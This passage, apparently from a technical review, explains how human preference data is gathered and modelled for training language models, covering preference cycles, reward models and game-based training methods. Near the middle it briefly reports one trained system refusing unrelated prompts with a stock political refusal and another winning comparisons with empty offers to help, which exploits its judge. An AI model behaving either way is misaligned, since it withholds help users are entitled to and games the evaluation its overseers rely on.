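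Other people relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut, which would make their earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is rarely possible to tell from choices alone which explanation is right, and they recommend asking people for their reasons.

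### Stable values or constructed preferences

Psychologists interpret these experiments in two ways. Some think people have stable values, and that the menu, the wording or the moment distorts how they express them. Others, including Slovic, think people often have no ranking in mind until someone asks, and construct a preference from whatever the question brings to their attention. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) side with Slovic and add that asking about a preference helps to form it.

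If values are stable, a person's choices, prices and ratings should all fit one ranking once each distortion is corrected for. If people construct their preferences, different methods will keep producing different rankings even after correction, and arbitrary experiences will affect later choices.

*Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) describes evidence for the view that people construct their preferences when they choose. Researchers offered shoppers leaving a supermarket either a 55% chance of 50 pence or a 15% chance of £1.50. The more prices on a shopper's receipt fell between those two amounts, the more likely the shopper was to choose the £1.50 gamble. Noguchi and Stewart think that people judge an amount by comparing it with others they have in mind. Each price between 50 pence and £1.50 adds an amount that the larger prize exceeds and the smaller one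 does not.

The same process can change how cautious a person appears. If the prizes in an experiment are £0, £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500, £200 is larger than five of the seven. If they are £0, £100, £200, £300, £400 and £500, it is larger than only two of the six. In an experiment of this kind, people who had seen mostly small prizes seemed more averse to risk. A learner that treated risk aversion as a fixed trait would partly be measuring the experimenter's choice of prizes.

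Other evidence for construction is weaker than it looks. *Learning What to Want* discusses an experiment in which children and capuchin monkeys seemed to like three colours of sticker or sweet equally. After choosing green over red, they tended to prefer blue to red, as if rejecting red had made them like it less. But the economist Keith Chen pointed out that slight existing preferences would produce the same result. Three rankings put green above red, and two of them also put blue above red. If all three are equally likely, they should choose blue over red two thirds of the time, even if choosing doesn't change their preferences.

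There is also evidence that some preferences are stable. In the kidney study, people gave their usual answer at least 80% of the time on average, even for the hardest pairs. Simonson and Tversky expect menu effects to be weak when people have well-established preferences, such as a brand they always buy. Kanwal and Tran report that choosing an option changes how much people like it mostly when their initial preference is weak or uncertain. People probably have stable preferences about some things and construct others when asked. If so, a system could reasonably give more weight to a preference that stays the same across several menus and wordings than to one observed many times in the same form.

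### Which effects people would endorse

When a system decides whether to act on a preference, the preference's stability matters less than whether the person would accept the influence on their choice once they knew about it. A person can form a preference on the spot and stand by it, or have a long-standing habit that they regret. The table gives plausible answers about whether people would accept each of the effects above.

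| Influence on the choice | Would people endorse it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Being hungry when the food arrives | Probably | They will want more food |
| Learning from the menu that the chef is good | Probably | The steak will be better |
| Thinking again about who should get a kidney | Probably | They may have noticed something important |
| Taking a middle option as a compromise | Unclear | Some people want to avoid extremes |
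| Naming a price instead of choosing | Unclear | Either answer could be the mistaken one |
| Seeing an inferior decoy | Probably not | It doesn't improve the other options |
| Being hungry a week before the food arrives | Probably not | The hunger will have passed |
| Having prices from a receipt in mind | Probably not | They have nothing to do with the gamble |

These answers are mostly guesses, because the experiments measured whether each influence changed people's choices but, with a few exceptions, did not ask whether people approved of it. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed some participants who had chosen one bet and put a higher price on the other. Most changed an answer after the interviewer explained the conflict, but a few insisted on keeping both answers. Simonson and Tversky report that people often justify a middle option as a compromise between extremes.

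That justification doesn't always work. In an earlier experiment by Simonson, 57% of people chose a 12-hour calculator battery with a 2% risk of corrosion over a 14-hour battery with a 4% risk. The share choosing the 12-hour battery rose to 66% when the list also included an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk, and fell to 40% when it instead included an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% risk. People could buy the same two batteries each time, so someone who wanted to avoid extremes would have to explain why a battery they couldn't buy should count as an extreme.

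Researchers could test directly which choice people endorse by showing them both of their choices, explaining what had changed between them and asking which one they would keep. The wording of that question might also affect the answer, so researchers would need to ask it in several ways. An answer that stayed the same across those wordings would be much better evidence of what a person values than either original choice.

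Until such tests exist, a designer has to decide case by case. An assistant that orders next week's snacks should consider how hungry its user will be when the snacks arrive, not how hungry the user is when the order is placed. If its records show only that the user was "hungry" when making a choice, it cannot tell the two apart.

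## Cycles in human feedback data and the models built to represent them

Developers of large language models work with comparisons from thousands of people, and usually know little about who made each one or why. When they pool these comparisons, cycles can appear even if every person has a consistent ranking. The standard training method averages such cycles away, but since 2023 researchers have proposed several methods that keep them.

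### How comparisons train a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train the language model towards high scores. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains, they first train the language model to imitate good answers, and later penalise it for moving too far from that starting point. If the penalty has weight β, the best possible result gives each answer y a probability proportional to

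(original probability of y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the answer's score. With a small β, the model almost always gives the highest-scoring answer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model's own probabilities to fit the comparisons. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, scoring each answer by how much training has raised its probability, so it can't represent a cycle either.

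### Where the cycles come from

The best-understood source of cycles is the Condorcet paradox, which can arise among annotators, the people who compare the answers. Suppose they are split equally among these three groups.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Majority preferences form a cycle when, for example, two thirds of annotators prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can agree with every majority unless there is such a cycle. With three answers and three annotators who each pick a ranking at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. The paper also shows that a cycle becomes more likely as the number of answers grows,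 and a chatbot can give an enormous number of answers to one prompt.

A single annotator who judges by several criteria, such as accuracy, length and tone, can also produce cycles. Random mistakes can add more.

Uneven attention also makes human feedback harder to interpret. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) points out that some differences between answers are obvious, while others, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer, take effort to find. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing the better answer equal the true difference in quality multiplied by the attention people give to that comparison. An even split can therefore mean either that two answers are equally good or that hardly anyone noticed the difference.

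Suppose A is the best of three answers and C the worst. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The last figure is higher because the flaw in C is easiest to see next to B. Every majority is right, and there is no cycle. But if each pair comes up 100 times, A wins 120 of its 200 comparisons and B wins 128 of its 200. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore ranks B above A, and more data of the same kind will not correct this. Liu and colleagues' result guarantees that there are scores that agree with every majority, but the usual fitting method doesn't find them.

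### How common cycles are in real feedback

There are few good figures on how often cycles occur in human feedback. To tell whether a person's judgments form a cycle, researchers need that person to compare every pair among the same three answers, preferably more than once. The datasets researchers have searched for cycles do not provide this.

The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Xing started with 57,477 of these comparisons and dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes among 32 models. Xing used Hodge decomposition to split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder. The remainder was 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the votes followed the Bradley–Terry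 formula exactly. Noise alone would produce a remainder this large less than 1% of the time.

Using a single score per model loses only about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or 0.0013 after allowing for noise, out of a maximum of one bit. The 4.2% cyclic remainder measures how far the log-odds fail to add up, not the share of people or triples with a cycle. Log-odds can fail to add up without a cycle. In the example with percentages of 60, 60 and 88, which has no cycle, the same calculation gives a remainder of 31%.

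Arena votes also come from different people with different prompts. If one model is best at code, another at poetry and a third at advice, pooled votes can form a cycle among the three models even if everyone agrees about every answer. Xing acknowledges that pooling could explain the result, and that the result does not establish limited attention as the cause.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found some cycles in 33,000 Arena conversations with 20 models, including one among three models in the lower half of the ranking. The paper's rankings still mostly agreed with Arena's own scores.

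Larger collections of preferences don't help much in finding cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. At least 1.2 million of them must come from a source that infers preferences from votes on discussion sites such as Reddit. It counts a comment as preferred to an earlier one if the later comment has a higher vote score. Because the scores rank the comments, these preferences cannot form a cycle within any one discussion, even if the voters' own preferences do.

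Jahan and colleagues did test for transitivity, but in language models acting as judges. In a similar test, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a transitivity violation rate of 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model. Such rates matter to developers who use these models in place of human annotators, but do not measure how often people's preferences form cycles.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) compared 20 answers to each of many prompts and found at least one cycle for 57% of the prompts. The study started from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It trained a separate reward model for each attribute and counted one answer as better than another if it won on most of the five. This rule can produce cycles even when each attribute ranks the answers consistently, so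 the cycles may come from the rule and from errors in the five models, even if no annotator had cyclic preferences. Twenty answers also contain 1,140 triples, and one cyclic triple is enough for a prompt to count.

### What a single score makes of a cycle

Suppose developers train a reward model on judgments from the three equal groups. If they collect the same number of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A, B and C the same score, as it did with the diner's three desserts.

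Now suppose they never compare A with C. The log-odds of a two-thirds majority are ln 2, or about 0.69, so the formula puts A 0.69 above B, and B 0.69 above C. A is then 1.39 above C, which gives:

P(A over C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.39)) = 0.8

In fact, only a third of annotators prefer A to C. The scores perfectly fit the comparisons the developers collected, so they cannot detect the mistake from the training data.

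Pásztor and colleagues use this example to show that the missing pair determines the winner. Leaving out the comparison of A with C puts A first, leaving out A with B puts B first, and leaving out B with C puts C first. Comparing a pair less often can also determine the winner. If developers compare A with C half as often as the other pairs, the formula ranks A first and predicts that 58% prefer it to C. If they compare A with C a tenth as often, it predicts 74%.

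Training the language model on these scores enlarges the error. If A, B and C were equally likely before training and the penalty weight β is 1, the trained model gives A 57% of the time, B 29% and C 14%. If β is 0.1, it gives A 99.9% of the time, even though two thirds of annotators prefer C to A. The restaurant had the same kind of influence over the diner's assistant when it listed its cookies last, but here the influence can occur without anyone intending it.

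### Scoring answers with vectors

A model that predicts preferences between pairs directly can avoid this problem. In the simplest version, the model reads both answers and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 predictions. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed a cheaper version that reads each answer once and gives it a vector, meaning a list of numbers, in place of a single score. With two numbers per answer, the log-odds that people prefer A to B are:

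s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score. We can picture each vector as an arrow on a dial, where an arrow beats any other that is less than half a turn ahead of it. If A, B and C are placed in that order, each a third of a turn ahead of the last, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With arrows of the right length, each of these preferences has a probability of exactly two thirds.

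The dial cannot represent a fourth answer that is better than all three, like the ice cream that the diner preferred to cake, cookies and fruit. The fourth answer's arrow would need A, B and C all to be less than half a turn ahead of it, and no position on the dial meets that condition. Huang and colleagues prove that longer vectors can represent some cycles together with an answer that beats every member, but that vectors of any fixed length cannot do this for every cycle.

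Their own model, published in May 2026, adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + (vector term for A and B)

The scores are meant to capture the part of people's preferences that fits a ranking, and the vectors to capture the cycles. A fourth answer with a high enough score beats the other three whichever way their vectors point. Another part of the model uses the prompt to adjust how much the vectors count. Both this model and the vector model learn from ordinary comparisons and, like a standard reward model, are trained to assign a high probability to the answer the annotator chose.

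Zhang and colleagues had to construct cycles to test whether vectors could learn them. They took answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and compared each pair of answers in a cycle on a different quality. This produced four test sets of 216 to 363 cases. Huang and colleagues built similar data but added a fourth answer that beats the other three. Their model learned these patterns faster and more accurately than vectors alone, and vectors with only two numbers failed to learn the cycles. Because the cycles were constructed, these tests show what the models can represent but don't show what people prefer.

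The gains are small on ordinary preferences. Huang and colleagues trained each kind of model on the same 80,000 comparisons, starting from two language models, and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of choosing the best of several answers.

| Type of preference model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One score (Bradley–Terry) | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Vector of two numbers | 55.3% | 70.1% |
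| Vector of four numbers | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| One score and a vector of two numbers | 57.6% | 71.0% |

Vectors alone were no better than a single score on average. The combined model scored 1.7 percentage points higher than a single score with the smaller language model, and 0.9 points higher with the larger one. Huang and colleagues highlight its lead on questions with several equally good answers, but with the larger language model that lead may be only one question, since the percentages (74.5% against 73.5%) match 76 and 75 correct answers out of 102.

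The gains were larger when the preference models were used to train a chatbot. After three rounds with the smaller preference model, a GPT model judged that the chatbot trained with the combined model won 46.8% of comparisons on a set of difficult prompts, against 40.9% for one trained with a single score. But the combined model also came with its own training schedule, which multiplied the score part by 1 + 1/√t in round t and the vector part by 1 − 1/√t. The vectors therefore had a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, so it is hard to credit them with most of the improvement.

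### Choosing an answer when every answer loses

A preference model that predicts a cycle among answers doesn't determine which one a chatbot should give. To address this, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. The method treats training as a game between two copies of the language model, in which each is trained to give the answer that people prefer. A preference function, which developers fit to human comparisons or obtain from an AI judge, determines which copy wins. The target is a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no other can beat more than half the time on average. As in standard training, a penalty keeps both copies close to the original model.

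With the three equal groups, a chatbot that always says A loses two thirds of the time to one that always says C. A chatbot that picks A, B and C with equal probability wins half the time against any rival, so the equal mix is the equilibrium. Unlike the Bradley–Terry ranking, this result doesn't depend on which pairs the developers collected, as long as the preference function is accurate for every pair.

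Pásztor and colleagues have the players move in turn, which economists call a Stackelberg game. A Leader answers first, and a Follower sees that answer and learns to give a better one. The Leader learns to give the answer that does best against the Follower's reply. In practice, one language model plays both parts, and the Follower's prompt includes the Leader's answer and a request to improve it.

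In the example, the Follower replies to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A. The Leader gains nothing by randomising, because the Follower sees the Leader's answer before replying. If one group is larger than the others, the Leader always gives that group's favourite.

The Follower's advantage for users appears when they ask for another answer. Someone in group 1, who likes A best, has a one-in-three chance of getting it on the first try under either method. With repeated draws from the Nash mix, the chance of having seen A rises to 56% after two answers and 70% after three. With the Follower, it rises to 67% after two and 100% after three, because the Follower goes through the whole cycle. But the Follower chooses each new answer because a majority prefers it to the previous one, so if this user already has A and asks for something better, they get C, which they like least.

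Pásztor and colleagues compared the methods by training small language models with their HelpSteer2 preference function. The table shows the share of comparisons each system won. A Follower's answer is its revision of the Leader's answer.

| Size of model (parameters) | Nash against scalar reward | Leader against scalar reward | Follower against scalar reward | Follower against Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
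| 0.5 billion | 61% | 61% | 66% | 59% |
| 1.5 billion | 80% | 69% | 83% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 83% | 66% | 80% | 49% |

Both methods clearly beat the scalar reward, but the Follower's lead over Nash disappeared in the larger models, even though the Follower had a first draft to work from.

The preference function used to judge these comparisons was also used to train the Nash and Stackelberg systems. The scalar system was trained to raise the average of the five attribute scores, which is a different goal from winning on most of them. The smallest scalar system ended up answering unrelated prompts with the same refusal to discuss politics. Against the untrained model, it won 85% of the time on brevity and 89% on simplicity, but only 32% on helpfulness, so a win over it is weak evidence about cycles. The preference function could also be exploited. One Stackelberg system won 85% of its comparisons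 with the untrained model by answering every prompt with a short, empty offer to help.

Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares answers and a correction removes the advantage of longer ones. The Follower scored 44.6%, compared with 33.4% for a version that other developers had trained with DPO from the same starting point. But on a test of following exact instructions, the Follower scored 61.9% and the DPO version 75.2%. The two models learned from different judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping cycles.

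In June 2026 Koriyama and Liang proposed a method that needs no opponent. It starts with an answer x and moves to another answer y with probability proportional to

(original probability of y) × exp(U(x, y))

where U(x, y) is larger the more people prefer y to x. This produces a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each step depends only on the current position. After many steps, the share of time the chain spends on each answer settles down, and these shares are the method's target. Developers have to learn only U, which they can fit to comparisons, and a way to sample the next answer.

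With the three equal groups, U can be the share of annotators who prefer y, minus one half. From A, the chain then has a 39% chance of moving to C, a 33% chance of staying at A, and a 28% chance of moving to B. In the long run it visits A, B and C equally often, the same mix that Nash learning gives.

Koriyama and Liang also consider a user who keeps asking until they get their favourite answer. This takes three answers on average under Nash learning. It takes two if the chain always moves to the answer that beats the current one, but that version multiplies U by a very large number. With the probabilities above, the average is 2.97, so almost all of the reduction depends on how strongly the chain follows the majority.

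They have not tested the method on a language model. Their main result is that scalar rewards, Nash learning and the Markov chain all lead to the same distribution of answers if the preferences contain no cyclic part. If the cyclic part is small, the Nash and Markov results are almost identical and differ from the scalar result by a small correction, most of which appears by the second step. A simulation with 20 options confirmed this. Methods that keep cycles should therefore make little difference unless the cycles are substantial.

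### Do the gains show that people's values are cyclic?

A model that can represent cycles may do better for reasons unrelated to cycles. Most RewardBench 2 questions require picking the one good answer out of four. A cycle has no best answer, so representing one cannot earn a model points on these questions. Huang and colleagues' improvement must have another source, perhaps the model's extra flexibility.

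Huang and colleagues' vectors probably don't contain only cycles. The vectors separate cycles from scores only if they average to zero. Otherwise, some answers have an advantage over the average opponent, and that advantage is just another score. In the trained model that Huang and colleagues checked, the two numbers in each vector averaged 0.13 and −0.51. They acknowledge that the vectors may be capturing part of the ranking.

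The most direct evidence that flexibility matters more than cycles comes from a larger set of Arena votes. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million votes on 129 language models and found that people judge closely related models more decisively than the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. For example, Llama 3 70B beats the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models imply 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that similar models share most of their quirks, so votes between them depend on the few details where one is better, while votes between unrelated models depend more on taste.

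They represent this by multiplying the difference in scores by a number k:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(r(A) − r(B))))

The value of k is 1 for unrelated models, 1.12 for models from the same company, 1.26 for different sizes of the same model, and 1.37 for different versions. Since k is always positive, the higher-scoring model is always more likely to win, so this formula can't produce a cycle. When it allowed for ties, a correction of this kind with four to six extra parameters predicted new votes better than both Bradley–Terry and models with hundreds of parameters. Most of that improvement came from allowing for ties. Models that can represent cycles, including the vector model, gained almost nothing in predicting new votes.

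This is good evidence that cycles add little to predictions about which chatbot people prefer overall. It does not settle whether preferences among answers to a single prompt form cycles, because each Arena score averages over many prompts. Bakshi and colleagues express the same reservation about applying their result to reward models.

Cycles in pooled data can also come from a mixture of consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this idea to language models, whose choices can form a cycle when researchers pool repeated answers to the same questions. A model that assumes several underlying rankings can recover the competing preferences behind such a cycle. The three groups of annotators are exactly this kind of mixture. A vector model would predict their pooled choices just as well, but it would wrongly imply that individual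 annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The published gains over scalar rewards in predicting pooled comparisons are therefore not evidence for or against cyclic values in any individual. To test for them, researchers would have to repeat the same comparisons with the same annotators, as Birnbaum did with gambles. He found real cycles in a minority of students, so some annotators may well have them too.

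### What a user gets from a randomised answer

With three groups of equal size, a chatbot that always answers A gives group 1 its favourite, group 3 its second choice and group 2 its least favourite. A chatbot that mixes the three answers equally gives every user each of these outcomes a third of the time. The mix distributes good and bad answers more evenly among users but doesn't produce more good ones.

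With unequal groups, it can produce fewer. If the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of users, the majorities still form a cycle, and Pásztor and colleagues' formula for the Nash mix gives these probabilities.

| Group | Share of users | Favourite | Chance of getting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | A | 50% |
| 2 | 35% | B | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | C | 30% |

Group 2 is larger than group 3 but gets its favourite less often, so the Nash mix does not represent the groups in proportion to their size. Under the mix, users get their favourite answer 34.5% of the time and their least favourite equally often. Always saying A would give 40% of users their favourite and 35% their least favourite. No rival chatbot can win a majority of comparisons against the Nash mix, but this guarantee may matter more to a developer than to a user.

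Randomising is also a problem when people rely on an answer. Someone who asks twice about a medicine or a contract may get different advice even though their situation has not changed. Pásztor and colleagues cite the need for consistent answers as a reason to prefer a Leader that commits to one. In creative work, such as suggesting names or opening lines, variety may be welcome.

If a person's own preferences are cyclic, choosing for them at random is hard to manipulate, because the order of the options no longer decides the outcome. But whatever they get, there is another option they would prefer. The three groups of annotators don't have this problem, because a chatbot that knew which group a user belonged to could always give that user their favourite.

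## Models that take context as an input, and how they generalise

A chatbot that aims to give each user the answer they would like best has to work out what kind of user is asking and predict what such a user prefers. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) treats these as two separate steps.

### Choosing a context, then judging within it

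One of their examples is the question "Why is the sky blue?" One answer explains what happens to sunlight, and another asks the reader to imagine a flashlight. A physics student would prefer the first and a five-year-old the second. An annotator who sees only the question has to guess who is asking, which may help explain why two annotators agree on only about 65% of such comparisons.

The two-step model first assigns a probability to each possible context z, given the prompt x. It then scores each answer y within each context, and the overall score is the average:

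u(x, y) = Σ p(z | x) × u(x, z, y)

This is the same kind of average as the one for Maurice's view of staying at home. It can give a different result from pooled comparisons, which show how many people prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 70% of the people who ask about a drug are curious students, for whom a short answer scores 2 points higher than a long one. The other 30% are patients, for whom the long answer scores 8 points higher because it includes a warning. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, about 62% of pooled comparisons favour the short answer, but on average the long one scores 1 point higher. The average makes sense only if a point means the same for students as for patients, which comparisons alone cannot establish.

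Pitis and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong such a model can be. Let Δ(c) be one answer's true lead over another in the correct context c, let Δ̂ be the model's estimate of that lead, and let ĉ be the context the model chose. Then:

error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term is the model's error in predicting preferences in the correct context. The second is the difference between its predictions for the correct context and for the one it chose.

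Suppose a child asks about the sky, and the flashlight answer leads by 2. The model estimates a lead of 1.8 for a child and −2.5 for a physics student. If it chooses the right context, its error is 0.2. If it assumes the reader is a student, it chooses the wrong answer, with an error of 4.5. If it puts the chance of a child at 70%, its average estimate is 0.51, which is too small but still favours the right answer. Guessing the wrong reader does no harm when both would like the same answer equally well, so a system needs to ask about the context only when its answer depends on it.

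Contexts can also be too detailed, which is the emptiness problem in a prediction task. A context such as "the preferred answer is the one about the flashlight" makes the second step trivial, but finding that context is as hard as answering the question.

### How well language models use a context

To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs. Both examples in a pair have the same prompt and the same two answers, but their contexts reverse which answer is better. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better answer discusses vitamins if the essay is for a nutrition class, or sales if it is for a business competition. Without the context, no model can beat chance on these pairs. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4's labels for at least 95% of a small sample.

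Each context was either a short criterion for a good answer or a longer scenario. Pitis and colleagues also invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo relabel the test answers as each user would. The table shows how often several models picked the labelled answer when given the context.

| Model | Criterion | Scenario | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7 billion parameters) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 70.7% |
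| The same model after training on the matched pairs | 98.5% | 96.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 73.8% |

Every model did best with the criterion, which is the most specific context, and worst with the profile, which has to cover every prompt. The training also raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on a set of contexts that other researchers had generated.

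Models sometimes failed to follow the context. In one test, the context told the model to rate poor answers higher, so it should have disagreed with most of the votes of Chatbot Arena users. The untrained Mistral model still agreed with the votes 65% of the time, compared with 78% without the instruction. After training, it agreed 52% of the time with the instruction.

The first step, choosing the context, was harder to improve. Arena votes come without a context, so GPT-4 guessed one from the prompt and the two answers. This raised the trained model's agreement with 1,000 votes by only 0.9 points, from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer had won, agreement rose to 90.9%, but a context written with that knowledge may just describe the winning answer. The 0.9-point gain is therefore a better guide to what a system could achieve with a new user.

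A model with no stated context can still behave as though it had assumed one. Without a profile, the trained model agreed with two of the five invented users only 31% and 37% of the time, so its default assumptions were worse than random guessing for these users. When GPT-4 inferred a profile from two of a user's comparisons, these figures rose to 56% and 51%. With 32 comparisons, they reached about 76%, close to the roughly 80% the model achieved with the true profiles. Real people may be harder to summarise, because GPT-4 made all of each invented user's choices by applying a single description.

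*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) replaces the written profile with a few example comparisons. Its reward model uses them to judge a new pair, giving a probability and a measure of its confidence. Its accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the number of examples increased. The method assumes that all the examples reflect the same criterion. The diner's Monday and Saturday choices reflect different criteria, so a learner would have to separate them before using them as examples, which requires knowing which contexts matter.

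### When context changes how much a feature matters

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) make the stronger assumption that a person's underlying preferences stay the same when the context changes. They describe a kitchen robot that can pass directly over a stove when it is off but should keep further away as it heats up. The owner prefers safety over speed in both cases, and the heat only makes distance from the stove more important for safety. Many learners would instead treat the hot stove as a new task and learn a new reward function for it.

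Their method describes each situation s by features that people can understand, such as distance from the stove. A learned function adjusts each feature to take account of the rest of the situation, producing what they call a calibrated feature, φ′. The reward is then a weighted sum:

R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + …

The weights θ represent the owner's trade-offs and stay the same in every context. When the stove is off, the calibrated distance should be the same everywhere, so distance does not affect the robot's choices.

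The same idea would let a learner predict what the diner would think of a dessert when in a hurry, even if it had never offered them that dessert in that situation. Suppose taste and convenience have equal weight, but convenience counts for a fifth of its usual value when the diner is relaxed and twice that usual value when they are in a hurry.

| Dessert | Taste | Convenience | Score when relaxed | Score in a hurry |
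|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Cookies | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Ice lolly | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 7 |

The learner can work out the effect of hurry from cake and cookies alone, and predict that an ice lolly will move from last place to first. A model that gives each dessert its own shift in score for each context, like the one with 22 numbers, could not predict this without seeing someone in a hurry choose an ice lolly. The prediction assumes that hurry affects the convenience of every dessert in the same way.

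We can't tell from a person's choices alone whether context has changed a feature or the weight they give it, because doubling either has the same effect on the score. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore also show people two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a single feature. If the feature is distance from a laptop, for example, an empty mug near the laptop is better than a full one. People can also answer that there is no difference, which helps the robot learn when a feature is irrelevant. The robot then learns the weights from ordinary preference questions.

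In simulations of a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a sharp utensil, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the other methods to reach the same accuracy. With five to ten questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. These counts exclude the preparatory questions that every method received first, so the benefit comes when a robot reuses what it has learned for new preferences. There were 100 preparatory questions, or 300 when all three features depended on context, and in that case the method's advantage was also smaller.

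The simulated people had rewards of exactly the form the method assumes. The experiment therefore shows that the method is efficient if trade-offs stay fixed, but it doesn't test whether they do. Trade-offs may change in an emergency. If a pan catches fire, the owner may suddenly care much more about speed than about the robot's arm.

Twelve people also taught the robot how close it should come to a person or a stove while carrying utensils of varying sharpness. They rated the calibrated features as a better match for their preferences than the unadjusted ones. The ratings improved as the number of questions rose from 25 to 50, then levelled off. For distance from a person, six participants wanted roughly the same behaviour and the other six described five different variations, so no single setting would have suited everyone. The participants judged pictures of what the robot had learned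 about one feature at a time, and did not test whether that learning carried over to a new task.

In the simulations, the method did not fully learn the paper's opening example, that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off, because randomly chosen questions didn't cover that case well enough. The user study avoided this problem by allowing only a few fixed levels of heat and sharpness.

### Stable values behind changing choices

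A person's choices can also depend on the menu even when their values and the importance of each feature stay the same. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, builds on a theory by co-author Andrew Howes and others that people make the best choice they can with limited mental abilities.

In one model, a person choosing a hotel has only a rough sense of how good each one is, but also notices, with occasional mistakes, which hotels are cheaper and which have better reviews. They combine these impressions and pick the hotel with the highest expected value. If a hotel beats a decoy on both price and reviews, that is evidence in its favour, so adding the decoy can make the person more likely to choose that hotel even though their values stay the same.

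A learner that uses this model infers a person's values from their choices. An exact calculation would have to include every impression the person might have had, so De Peuter and colleagues train two neural networks to approximate it. They compare their model with the Bradley–Terry model and with a "linear context" model, which lets the average features of the menu change the weight of each feature but does not explain why they would. They also combine their model with the linear one.

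The most informative test used people's judgments of which of two voting districts was more compact. The models learned from these judgments and then ranked other sets of districts, which small groups of people had ranked separately. Agreement between two rankings is 1 if they are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model | Error in predicting new choices (lower is better) | Agreement with separate rankings |
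|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 0.16 |
| Linear context | 3,305 | 0.29 |
| Limited mental abilities | 3,371 | 0.62 |
| Combined | 3,276 | 0.53 |

The linear context model predicted choices better than the model of limited abilities, but its ranking was much further from the one people gave. It put about 64% of pairs in the same order as people did (an agreement of 0.29), compared with about 81% (0.62) for the model of limited abilities. A learner chosen only for how accurately it predicts choices could therefore be worse at identifying what people think.

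There were only six sets of rankings, and good agreement depended on constraints that De Peuter and colleagues placed on some of the models, partly using their own prior knowledge. People may also agree more about the shape of a district than about what they value. For individual preferences, the evidence comes from 75 people who chose among three rental properties. After up to 25 well-chosen questions to each person, both new models predicted that person's other choices better than the competing models.

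The model treats the menu as a source of information and error. If someone like Erna left the last apple to be polite, the model would wrongly treat her choice as a mistake about how good the apple was, unless a designer had added politeness to the features.

An older model does not assume that values are stable. *Learning What to Want* (2015) models a person who remembers which options were acceptable on past menus and averages those memories, giving more weight to menus that resemble the current one. Suppose that on a menu of cake and cookies, the diner found cake acceptable 40% of the time and cookies 60%. On a menu of cake and fruit, the diner found cake acceptable 90% of the time. When all three are offered, the diner gives the two earlier menus equal weight, because each shares two options with the new one. Cake averages 65%, while cookies, which were on only one of the earlier menus,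 stay at 60%. Cake therefore scores higher, even though cookies scored higher when only those two were offered.

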